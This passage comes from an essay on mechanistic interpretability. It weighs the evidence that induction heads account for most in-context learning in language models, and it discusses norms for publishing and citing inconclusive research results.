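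Dahiya and Blondin then used a different intervention for each of three questions about the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

To test whether some heads were causing the wrong preference, they chose a set of heads using separate prompts and replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name. The logit difference improved by 0.804, 0.285 and 0.381 in the three models, so these heads were contributing to the wrong preference.

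To test whether these heads copied the name, the researchers changed only the information that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. They substituted the other name rather than an average, because an average removes everything specific to the prompt. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name in every model. This is good evidence that the heads copied a name rather than favouring the wrong answer for some other reason.

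In the fully trained models, one head strongly suppresses the repeated name. In the smallest model, this head placed less than 1 per cent of its attention on the second "John" at the worst point in training, but 85 per cent 1,000 steps later. To test whether the developed head could fix the problem, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. Unlike an activation swap, this lets the early model compute its own activations using the head's final weights.

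| Parameters | Logit difference before | After the transplant | Share of the eventual improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3 |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9 |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5 |

The transplant made all three models prefer the right name on average. The head's later weights are therefore enough to correct much of the failure, even when the rest of the model has not been trained further. This does not show that the head contributed the same share of the improvement during training, because other components were changing too.

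The logit difference compares only the two names. At the worst point, the smallest model's most likely next token was neither name on 98.67 per cent of prompts. The experiment therefore explains a change in the relative logits of the two names better than it explains what the model would output.

A similar transplant could test the 2022 hypothesis more directly than timing can. Researchers could copy the weights of induction heads and their previous-token heads into a checkpoint from just before the phase change, then measure the token-loss difference. A large rise would show that the circuit can produce much of the improvement without the other changes that normally accompany it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the earlier model might represent tokens in a way the transplanted heads cannot use.

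## Reading the weights, and extrapolating from small models to large ones

Ablations and activation swaps show what a circuit does by changing a running model. In a small attention-only model, researchers can also work out what a head will do from its weights alone. Reading the weights provides the most direct evidence that induction heads work as described. However, the 2022 hypothesis is about large models, whose weights Olsson and colleagues could not read in this way.

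### Matching and copying in the weights

An attention head's query and key weights determine where it attends, and its value and output weights determine what it then adds to the residual stream. In a model without MLP layers, researchers can multiply either pair of weights by the weights that convert between tokens and vectors to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

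The table for the second job, C, gives the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. A head copies if each token mainly raises its own logit. With the 65,536-token vocabulary of the 2022 models, C has about 4.3 billion entries, so researchers summarise it by its eigenvalues. These are the numbers λ for which some combination of tokens v satisfies

C v = λ v

If an eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to the combination of tokens in its eigenvector raises the logits of that same combination. Suppose the vocabulary is just "Dursley" and "Potter". A head that copies both names perfectly has eigenvalues of 1 and 1. A head that swaps them, promoting "Potter" when it attends to "Dursley" and vice versa, has eigenvalues of 1 and −1. Mostly positive eigenvalues are a sign of copying, but not proof. Suppose attending to "Dursley" raises only the logit of "Dursley", by 1, while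 attending to "Potter" raises the logit of "Potter" by 1 and that of "Dursley" by 5. Both eigenvalues are still 1, even though the head promotes "Dursley" more than "Potter" when it attends to "Potter".

The table for the first job, M, shows whether the head matches. For a head in the second layer, the attention score from position i to position j includes a term that depends on the current token and on the token before position j:

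score(i → j) = M(xᵢ, xⱼ₋₁) + other terms

The previous-token head supplies xⱼ₋₁, so if M is largest when its two tokens are the same, the induction head matches prefixes. According to Olsson and colleagues, every induction head in the small models that Anthropic had examined by then had a matching term of this kind driving its attention and a copying table with positive eigenvalues. These two properties explain why the heads can continue sequences of random tokens that never occurred in training.

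Conclusions from reading weights can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers later found a bug in the code that measured which heads feed into which. The corrected results confirmed the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads. They also showed that two of the induction heads drew on another head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit was a simplification even in a two-layer model.

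### A version based on positions

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second way to build an induction head in GPT-2, a model that adds each token's position to the residual stream. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" occupies positions 3 and 4, and "Mrs" occurs again at position 40.

1. At position 40, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, 3.
2. The induction head's query moves this position forward by one, to 4.
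3. The induction head attends to position 4 and copies "Dursley".

This version predicts the same token as the usual circuit but doesn't need a previous-token head. The models in the 2022 study cannot use it because they do not put positions in the residual stream. Two heads can therefore fit the behavioural definition of an induction head but compute their attention differently, and searching GPT-2's weights for the usual matching term could miss some of its induction heads.

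### Why the weights do not give a share

An attention head that searches earlier text for the current token and copies the token that came next should help the model more as the text gets longer, because there are more earlier examples to find. Olsson and colleagues use this to argue that induction heads must account for some in-context learning. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from this argument what fraction of in-context learning the heads account for.

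An induction head's weights alone don't determine how much it contributes to the token-loss difference, which also depends on the text and the rest of the model. Suppose the head triples the probability of the right token whenever it finds a correct match, which lowers the loss on that token by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. If it finds such a match for 10 per cent of tokens at position 500 and for none at position 50, it adds 0.11 nats to the token-loss difference, about a quarter of the usual 0.4. With the same weights but matches for 30 per cent of tokens at position 500, it adds 0.33 nats, or about four fifths. The benefit would be smaller if other heads already predicted the same tokens.

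For two-layer attention-only models, the researchers add an argument by elimination. The only other obvious candidate is a simpler kind of copying head, which promotes tokens that have already appeared without checking what came before them. One-layer models also have these heads, yet develop little in-context learning. The argument is sensible for a model with so few alternatives, but the researchers grade it only "weak" as evidence for the majority claim and do not apply it to models with MLP layers.

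### Causal scrubbing

The formula for the attention score above ends in "other terms", and someone reading the weights has to judge which of them matter. Researchers at Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads with a method called causal scrubbing. Any hypothesis about a circuit implies that some of the information inside the model is irrelevant, so the researchers replace all of that information with values from a different text, chosen at random. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

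They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which were induction heads, and measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. Running the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads were worth 0.053. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this that survives scrubbing:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

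The first hypothesis, the textbook circuit, was that an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back, and the content it copies only on the token it attends to. This hypothesis recovered 35 per cent.

The researchers then added to the hypothesis step by step. The table gives the percentage recovered when they scrubbed the three parts of the induction heads' input one at a time and all together.

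| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Content | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Plus heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Plus exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

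The first addition matters because first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way that the induction heads can use. The second allows a head to match on more than one token, so that a repeated pair is a stronger match than a single repeated token. The third covers three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token, so their output is much the same as if they attended only to the current token. The last covers cases where the previous-token head attends to a different token, such as just after "a" or "an".

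In every row, the combined figure is within about two points of the product of the other three (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36). Three moderately accurate claims can therefore combine into a poor account of the whole mechanism, and testing each claim separately would not have revealed this.

The 35 per cent is a share of what the induction heads contribute, not of in-context learning. The textbook circuit therefore leaves out most of what makes these two heads useful, even in a very small model. The final hypothesis is still recognisably about induction, but it is less specific, and a hypothesis that allowed every input to matter would recover 100 per cent while explaining nothing. The researchers also raised the scores by choosing tokens that suit induction, and the same hypotheses recovered less when tested on all tokens.

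### An induction head in three parameters

Reading the weights of a trained model does not explain why training produced them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues derive the reason mathematically for the item–label task, where each list of pairs ends with a repeated item whose label the model has to supply. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. Each layer writes its output to its own part of the vector instead of adding it to a shared residual stream.

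If items and labels are vectors of length D, this model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can only move these weights within a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever D is. The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction.

Most of the simplification comes from the last assumption. If rotating all the items leaves the data statistically unchanged, the average update to the weights cannot favour any direction. A block of weights that acts on items or labels must then be a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves one number to learn. A block that acts on positions has two, because it can also shift attention from a label to its item. Other blocks stay at zero. The first layer has 3 numbers to learn, the second has 12 and the output has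 4, for a total of 19.

Only three of the 19 parameters became large during training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and one outputs that label. Together they form an induction head. When the researchers trained only these three and held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so it can form without the others.

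They also prove, for a version with only these three parameters and under some further assumptions, that the output develops first, then matching, then attention to the previous item. The order was different in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues tracked, where previous-token heads formed before induction heads. The task probably explains the difference, because the previous token is useful for many predictions in ordinary text but only for induction in the item–label task.

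The three parameters therefore account for the induction head in a task that requires only an induction head. Real words do have preferred directions, since "Dursley" and "the" are not interchangeable, and a language model has many other patterns to learn. The result is good evidence that ordinary training can build this circuit without other mechanisms, but it is not evidence of how much a large model uses it.

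### Heads that translate and match patterns

To connect induction heads with more sophisticated abilities, Olsson and colleagues looked for examples in their 13-billion-parameter model. They describe three heads that all pass the usual tests on random tokens:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

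The researchers gave the translation head the same sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, moving out of sequence where the word order differed. It did not always raise the logit of the right word directly, and its copying score is low. They guess that later layers process its output further.

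For the third head, they wrote lines such as "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0". The label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25 per cent if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines. It often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but had the wrong pattern.

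These examples make the looser version of the hypothesis, in which similar items count as matches, much more believable. The same head might do both jobs because copying is translation from a language into itself. But the examples are three chosen heads out of 1,600, and the researchers did not remove them to see whether the model got worse at translation or pattern matching. They graded this evidence as showing only "plausibility", which is fair.

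Later work on translation shows why the examples are not stronger evidence. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped activations between prompts to look for heads that copy whole words. Suppose the next word is "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies only the next token should raise the probability of "w". If a head's output also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head may be copying the whole word.

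The heads that scored highest on copying words were mostly different from those that scored highest on copying random tokens, and the two scores were not correlated. Feucht and colleagues then removed each group separately from Llama-2-7B. Removing the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the word-copying heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token-copying heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B.

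In another test, they took the outputs of the word-copying heads while the model was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. These heads evidently carry meanings that do not depend on the language. This is very close to the loose copying that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

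The results therefore support the idea of loose copying but undermine the inference from literal copying to translation. Some heads attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and the 2022 translation head may have been one of them. But prefix-matching scores, which Olsson and colleagues tracked during training, poorly predict which heads a model relies on for translation.

### Similar curves at every size

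The last argument for the 2022 hypothesis is that large models resemble small ones. Olsson and colleagues observe that the phase change looks similar in every model with more than one layer. Since induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in the smallest models, the simplest explanation is that they are responsible for most of it in the largest ones too. The researchers would expect a visible sign if the mechanism changed at some size, and they see none.

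Their best answer is the alternative described earlier, that other mechanisms built from chained heads form at the same time and matter more in large models. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs in which the first head can feed the second. The 40-layer model, with 40 heads per layer, has 1,248,000. Most of these pairs presumably do nothing useful together, but the number of possible alternatives grows far faster than the number of heads.

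As with timing, a match between the curves shows only that the totals agree, although a mismatch would have been evidence against the hypothesis. For example, induction heads could contribute 0.35 of the 0.40 nats in a small model and 0.15 in a large one, with other mechanisms making up the difference. Both models would have the same token-loss difference, and their induction heads could have the same prefix-matching scores.

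Some measurements also changed with model size. Before the phase change, loss fell faster in large models than in small ones, and afterwards it fell faster in small ones. Models with more than 16 layers had a few heads that matched prefixes but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. The measurements were less uniform than the argument suggests, though they don't show that induction heads matter less in large models.

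In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for the premise of the main objection. They tracked several kinds of head in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, at around the same time as successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday". Name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of repeated words, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Name-mover heads depend on information from earlier heads, so they are the sort of rival that Olsson and colleagues had in mind. These results show that rivals form early enough to affect the token-loss difference. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did not measure how much the rivals contribute to it, so the results don't show that they matter more.

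The same study also offers some support for extrapolation. On the task about Mary and John, models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used broadly the same algorithm, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and number of components across four tasks. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The smallest models can also be unrepresentative. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares five Pythia models on a task where the four larger ones answered at least 92.9 per cent of questions correctly. The 70-million-parameter model answered only 30 to 67 per cent correctly, and its circuits differed from the others' on several measures.

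Extrapolation is difficult partly because two models can have "the same" circuit in several senses. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five: the components may do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit in similar places, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on previous-token attention in nine training runs at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. This attention emerged at about 2 billion training tokens in every run, though larger models developed it somewhat earlier and more strongly. A single curve accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its strength. The heads' positions were much less consistent.

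Repeated runs make this better evidence of consistency than the single runs of 2022, though all these models share a training recipe. But a circuit could be the same in all five of Trott's senses and still produce most of a capability in one model and little of it in another. To extrapolate the share of a capability that a circuit produces, researchers need to measure that share at several model sizes. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations come closest to this. Ablating induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than ablating function vector heads did, but the gap narrowed as models grew. If that trend continues, it suggests that induction heads play a smaller role in the largest models, whereas the similar curves suggest that their role stays constant.

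## Whether to publish inconclusive evidence

Olsson and colleagues published their hypothesis about large models without the ablations that could have tested it directly. They reasoned that other researchers could build on the results and establish the claim more firmly, and that indirect evidence would probably become common as interpretability advanced. They therefore hoped to "establish a norm of reporting it" even when the evidence was inconclusive.

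The second reason to publish inconclusive evidence is that interpretability researchers want to understand the largest models, but current methods let them read a whole circuit from the weights only in very small ones. If they published only complete explanations, they would have little to say about the models that matter most for safety. Olsson and colleagues compared their approach with neuroscience, where researchers learn about part of a brain by watching it develop, studying patients with injuries to it and perturbing it in animals.

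The first reason has held up well. For example, Olsson and colleagues showed that one head in their largest model usually attended to the right lines in a pattern-matching task, but they did not measure whether the model could do the task without that head. Crosbie and Shutova pointed this out in 2024 and designed their ablations to test it. The HAPAX experiment and Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with function vector heads also started from Olsson and colleagues' 2022 hypothesis, and both showed limits to it that the original data could not have revealed.

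### Grades for each argument

The summary table in the 2022 paper gives only the strongest argument for each claim and type of model. Olsson and colleagues also graded each of their six arguments separately. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads contribute the majority of in-context learning, with a dash where they gave none:

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
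|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Examples of abstract matching | – | – | Plausibility |
| Reading the weights | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Extrapolation from small models | – | – | Analogy |

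The last column shows how weak the evidence was for large models, and that ablation was the obvious next experiment. This is much more useful than a general warning that the results are preliminary.

The grades have weaknesses too. Olsson and colleagues assigned them to their own work and did not define them, so another researcher might call the same evidence "weak". "Plausibility" and "analogy" name a type of argument without giving its strength. The paper's wording is also less consistent outside the tables. Olsson and colleagues describe the evidence as "preliminary and indirect" in the abstract, but call the overall case "relatively strong, though not conclusive" in the main text. One section heading introduces arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning", without a hedge.

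### Selective publication

Another argument for reporting inconclusive evidence is that readers otherwise see a misleading selection of results. Publication bias means a study's chance of publication depends on what it found. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) explains that the published tests of a claim then differ systematically from all the tests researchers ran.

Suppose that an interpretability method works in a quarter of the cases where researchers try it, and that they publish half of their successes but only a tenth of their failures. The success rate in print is

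(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 62.5%

If researchers published only conclusive evidence, readers would think that the method usually works. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have linked the bias toward publishing positive results to more false positives in science generally, and argues that the rapid growth of machine learning makes the problem more pressing in that field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that interpretability papers often present carefully selected examples and may leave out failures or how often the method works.

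Research on sparse autoencoders gives some idea of the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people can understand. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) noted that there were few negative results on whether these features help with practical tasks. Each success they listed covered a single example, and some had more rigorous comparisons than others.

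A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) referred to "a growing number of negative results" and added one of their own, using artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Selective publication or a lack of careful tests could explain why such results were rare before 2025.

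Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published another negative result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones that used new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did this almost perfectly. A classifier that used about 20 sparse-autoencoder features did well on prompts like those in its training data but distinctly worse on new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

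The DeepMind researchers did not think this work was a good fit for a paper, so they posted it online as research notes. Together with other groups' negative results, it led them to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They would not have done so based on their own experiment alone, and they thought no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much. Several weak results can together justify a decision, but only if researchers can see them all.

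However, selective publication is a reason to follow the 2022 norm only if the norm covers failures as well as successes. In the example above, suppose researchers start publishing suggestive successes too, so that 90 per cent of successes are published but still only 10 per cent of failures. The success rate among published results rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent, further from the true 25 per cent. If researchers also publish half of their failures, it falls to 37.5 per cent. Olsson and colleagues did report some results that did not fit their hypothesis, such as an induction head whose removal had the opposite effect from removing the others.

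Researchers have proposed or created several outlets for such results:

- **Informal updates.** Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes minor findings that the team will probably never turn into a paper. It asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The warning is candid, but it applies equally to everything in the update, so it gives readers less information than a grade for each claim.
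- **A conference track for criticism.** Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, because machine learning conferences have no robust process for correcting flawed papers after accepting them.
- **Review before results.** *HARK Side of Deep Learning* suggests that reviewers assess a hypothesis and the design of its experiments, and that the paper then appear whatever the results. It acknowledges that this would not suit every paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

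### How later papers restated the claim

Careful hedges do little good if other researchers drop them when they cite the work. Researchers who cited the 2022 hypothesis dropped some of its hedges, though not steadily.

The most visible change was in how certain the claim sounded. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports in one sentence that Olsson and colleagues "found" that circuits play a crucial role in most in-context learning, and in the next that they argued for a "hypothesis" that induction heads "may serve as the primary mechanistic source". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives only the stronger version, that researchers found induction heads "to be crucial even for general cases of ICL" (in-context learning).

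Other surveys used more cautious wording. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the heads as "assumed critical" because they appear at the same time as the capability, which accurately summarizes the timing argument. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) calls them "believed to be critical", which keeps the uncertainty but leaves out the reason for the belief. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* states only that Olsson and colleagues "attributed" the ability to induction heads, which is true but does not indicate how confident they were.

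Some papers misstated the scope of the evidence. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), the 2022 study showed that ablating induction heads "wipes out most in-context learning". This is fair for the small attention-only models, but Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on large models. Yin and Steinhardt made the opposite mistake by describing the initial evidence as coming from attention-only models with one to three layers, although the study covered 34 models with up to 40 layers. Both descriptions omit that the evidence was strong for small models and weak for large ones.

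The measure of in-context learning also changed, which may have caused the most confusion. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the fall in loss over a long passage. *A Practical Review* defines in-context learning as adapting to new tasks from instructions or a few examples, then cites the 2022 result as if it were about that ability. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) correctly reports that Olsson and colleagues "argue" for their claim, but adds that Crosbie and Shutova later corroborated it. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, so their result could not confirm a claim about loss. The same paragraph of the 2026 paper omits Yin and Steinhardt's finding, available more than a year earlier, that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models.

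Two more surveys differ in how well they preserve the 2022 study's hedges. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says the study provided "six lines of evidence" that induction heads are a primary mechanism, but does not mention that some lines were much weaker than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* limits the ablation evidence to attention-only models, although it is less careful about the smeared-key experiment. These examples are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often hedges disappear, but they suggest that whether a hedge disappears depends more on the care of individual writers than on the age of the claim.

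The abstract of the 2022 paper briefly summarized the result with its important limits: causal evidence for small attention-only models and correlational evidence for larger models with MLPs. A literature review that gives the result one sentence has to leave out some detail, but that sentence could have included both kinds of evidence, and none of the passages above does. I would therefore blame the citing papers more than the decision to publish, though the unhedged section heading can't have helped.

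### Research agendas and lower standards

Suggestive results can also draw researchers into unproductive work. Smith and colleagues speculate that the interpretability community is "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders. They think doing so much work on the method made most sense while people hoped it would transform the field.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly "tricked" them at first. Each time they looked hard for a strong alternative method to compare against, the advantage of sparse autoencoders disappeared. Publishing the first results would have added to the early enthusiasm and given other researchers more reason to pursue sparse autoencoders.

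This is a good reason to run the obvious checks before publishing, but a weaker reason to withhold results when the decisive experiment isn't feasible. The 2022 paper is an intermediate case. A full set of ablations on the large models would have taken too much compute, but removing all the induction heads at once from one finished model would have directly tested the weakest part of the hypothesis.

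A norm of accepting partial evidence could also make it harder for reviewers to reject weak claims. If researchers can publish a correlation as long as they call the evidence "medium", they have less incentive to look for anything stronger. They can then end up claiming more than their evidence supports, even in the original paper, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe as a recurring pattern in the field.

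### An audit of causal claims

In May 2026, Lin and Liu checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One person coded each of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, using four questions. Two people then independently coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. The table gives a range for the 30 papers where the count depends on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

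| Question | Ten papers | Thirty papers | Coders agreed (%) | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly | 18–22 implicitly | 80 | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly | 0 in a dedicated section | 57 | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | 0 fully, 3 partly | – | 77 | 0.52 |
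| Does it use a performance measure in place of assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly | 19–26 yes | 77 | 0.43 |

The last question is whether each paper treats a result such as a large patching effect as support for a causal claim without explaining why the effect identifies the mechanism. Only two of the ten papers clearly avoided this, and both were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

Cohen's κ corrects the coders' agreement for chance:

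κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed on the question about assumptions for 57 per cent of papers, but κ was only 0.26, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42 per cent. They disagreed about whether informal remarks on a study's limitations count as partly stating its assumptions. Another coder went through the same 30 papers, and that coder's agreement with the strictly resolved codes on this question was hardly better than chance (κ = 0.08).

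Lin and Liu take the low agreement as further evidence that papers do not state their assumptions clearly. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little information to answer the question. High agreement would presumably have supported their position too, so this part of the argument is weak.

The counts also do not estimate how common the problem is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, because they chose the papers deliberately. Even if they had picked ten papers at random and found no dedicated section in any of them, up to about 26 per cent of the literature could still have such sections, at 95 per cent confidence. The 30 papers add almost nothing on this point, since the coders saw only abstracts.

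Requiring a dedicated section is also a demanding test, because researchers can state an assumption where they use it. Olsson and colleagues did this when they explained why ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. Their paper was not one of the ten audited papers, but it would probably have counted as partial disclosure. The audit is best read as showing that ten papers, several of them influential, lacked a section that Lin and Liu would like papers to include.

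They propose that conferences adopt the following rule for papers:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy for establishing the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or name a finding that would count against it.
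5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The rule comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect have to defend the assumptions behind it. Lin and Liu respond to three objections, including some researchers' view that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. But researchers could then avoid the rule by replacing "causes" with "is involved in" and leaving readers to draw the same conclusion.

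They respond to the objection that formal disclosure is premature by arguing, convincingly, that researchers would only have to state assumptions their experiments already rely on. They also accept that the sections could turn into boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for substance. But the templates they provide for researchers to copy might encourage boilerplate.

### Comparing the remedies

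Researchers can make inconclusive evidence safer to publish in at least four ways. The table shows how each would apply to the 2022 hypothesis.

| Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded claims | "Medium, correlational" for the majority claim in large models | Researchers grade themselves, on no shared scale |
| Stated assumptions | With attention frozen, the heads' contributions to the logits are additive | The list can become a formality |
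| Named rival explanations | Other chained heads form at the same time and contribute more | The right explanation may be missing |
| Results that would count against the claim | Removing all induction heads from a large model lowers the token-loss difference by less than half | Backup heads could produce the same result |

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence and considered rival explanations well. They warned, for instance, that additional mechanisms might drive in-context learning later in training, and Yin and Steinhardt later found that function vector heads kept strengthening long after the phase change. Olsson and colleagues were less specific about what would refute their hypothesis. For the smeared-key experiment, they described what to expect if induction heads were the main mechanism or only one of several. For large models, they asked why their measurements showed no sign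 of a change in mechanism, but named no result that would have led them to abandon the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

The last remedy seems the most valuable, because it is hard to apply without making the claim precise. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers specify the exact quantity they want to know and the intervention that would measure it. The 2022 hypothesis might have read: "In models with more than a billion parameters, replacing the outputs of all heads above a stated prefix-matching score with their averages removes more than half of the token-loss difference." This version covers only heads that pass the literal-copying test, so looser matching would need its own test.

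Other researchers would have known from a sentence like that which experiment to run and which measure to use. They would also have seen that few-shot accuracy was a separate question, and would have been less likely to mistake Crosbie and Shutova's ablations for confirmation. If reviewers had approved the threshold before anyone ran the ablations, nobody could have moved it afterwards to fit the result.
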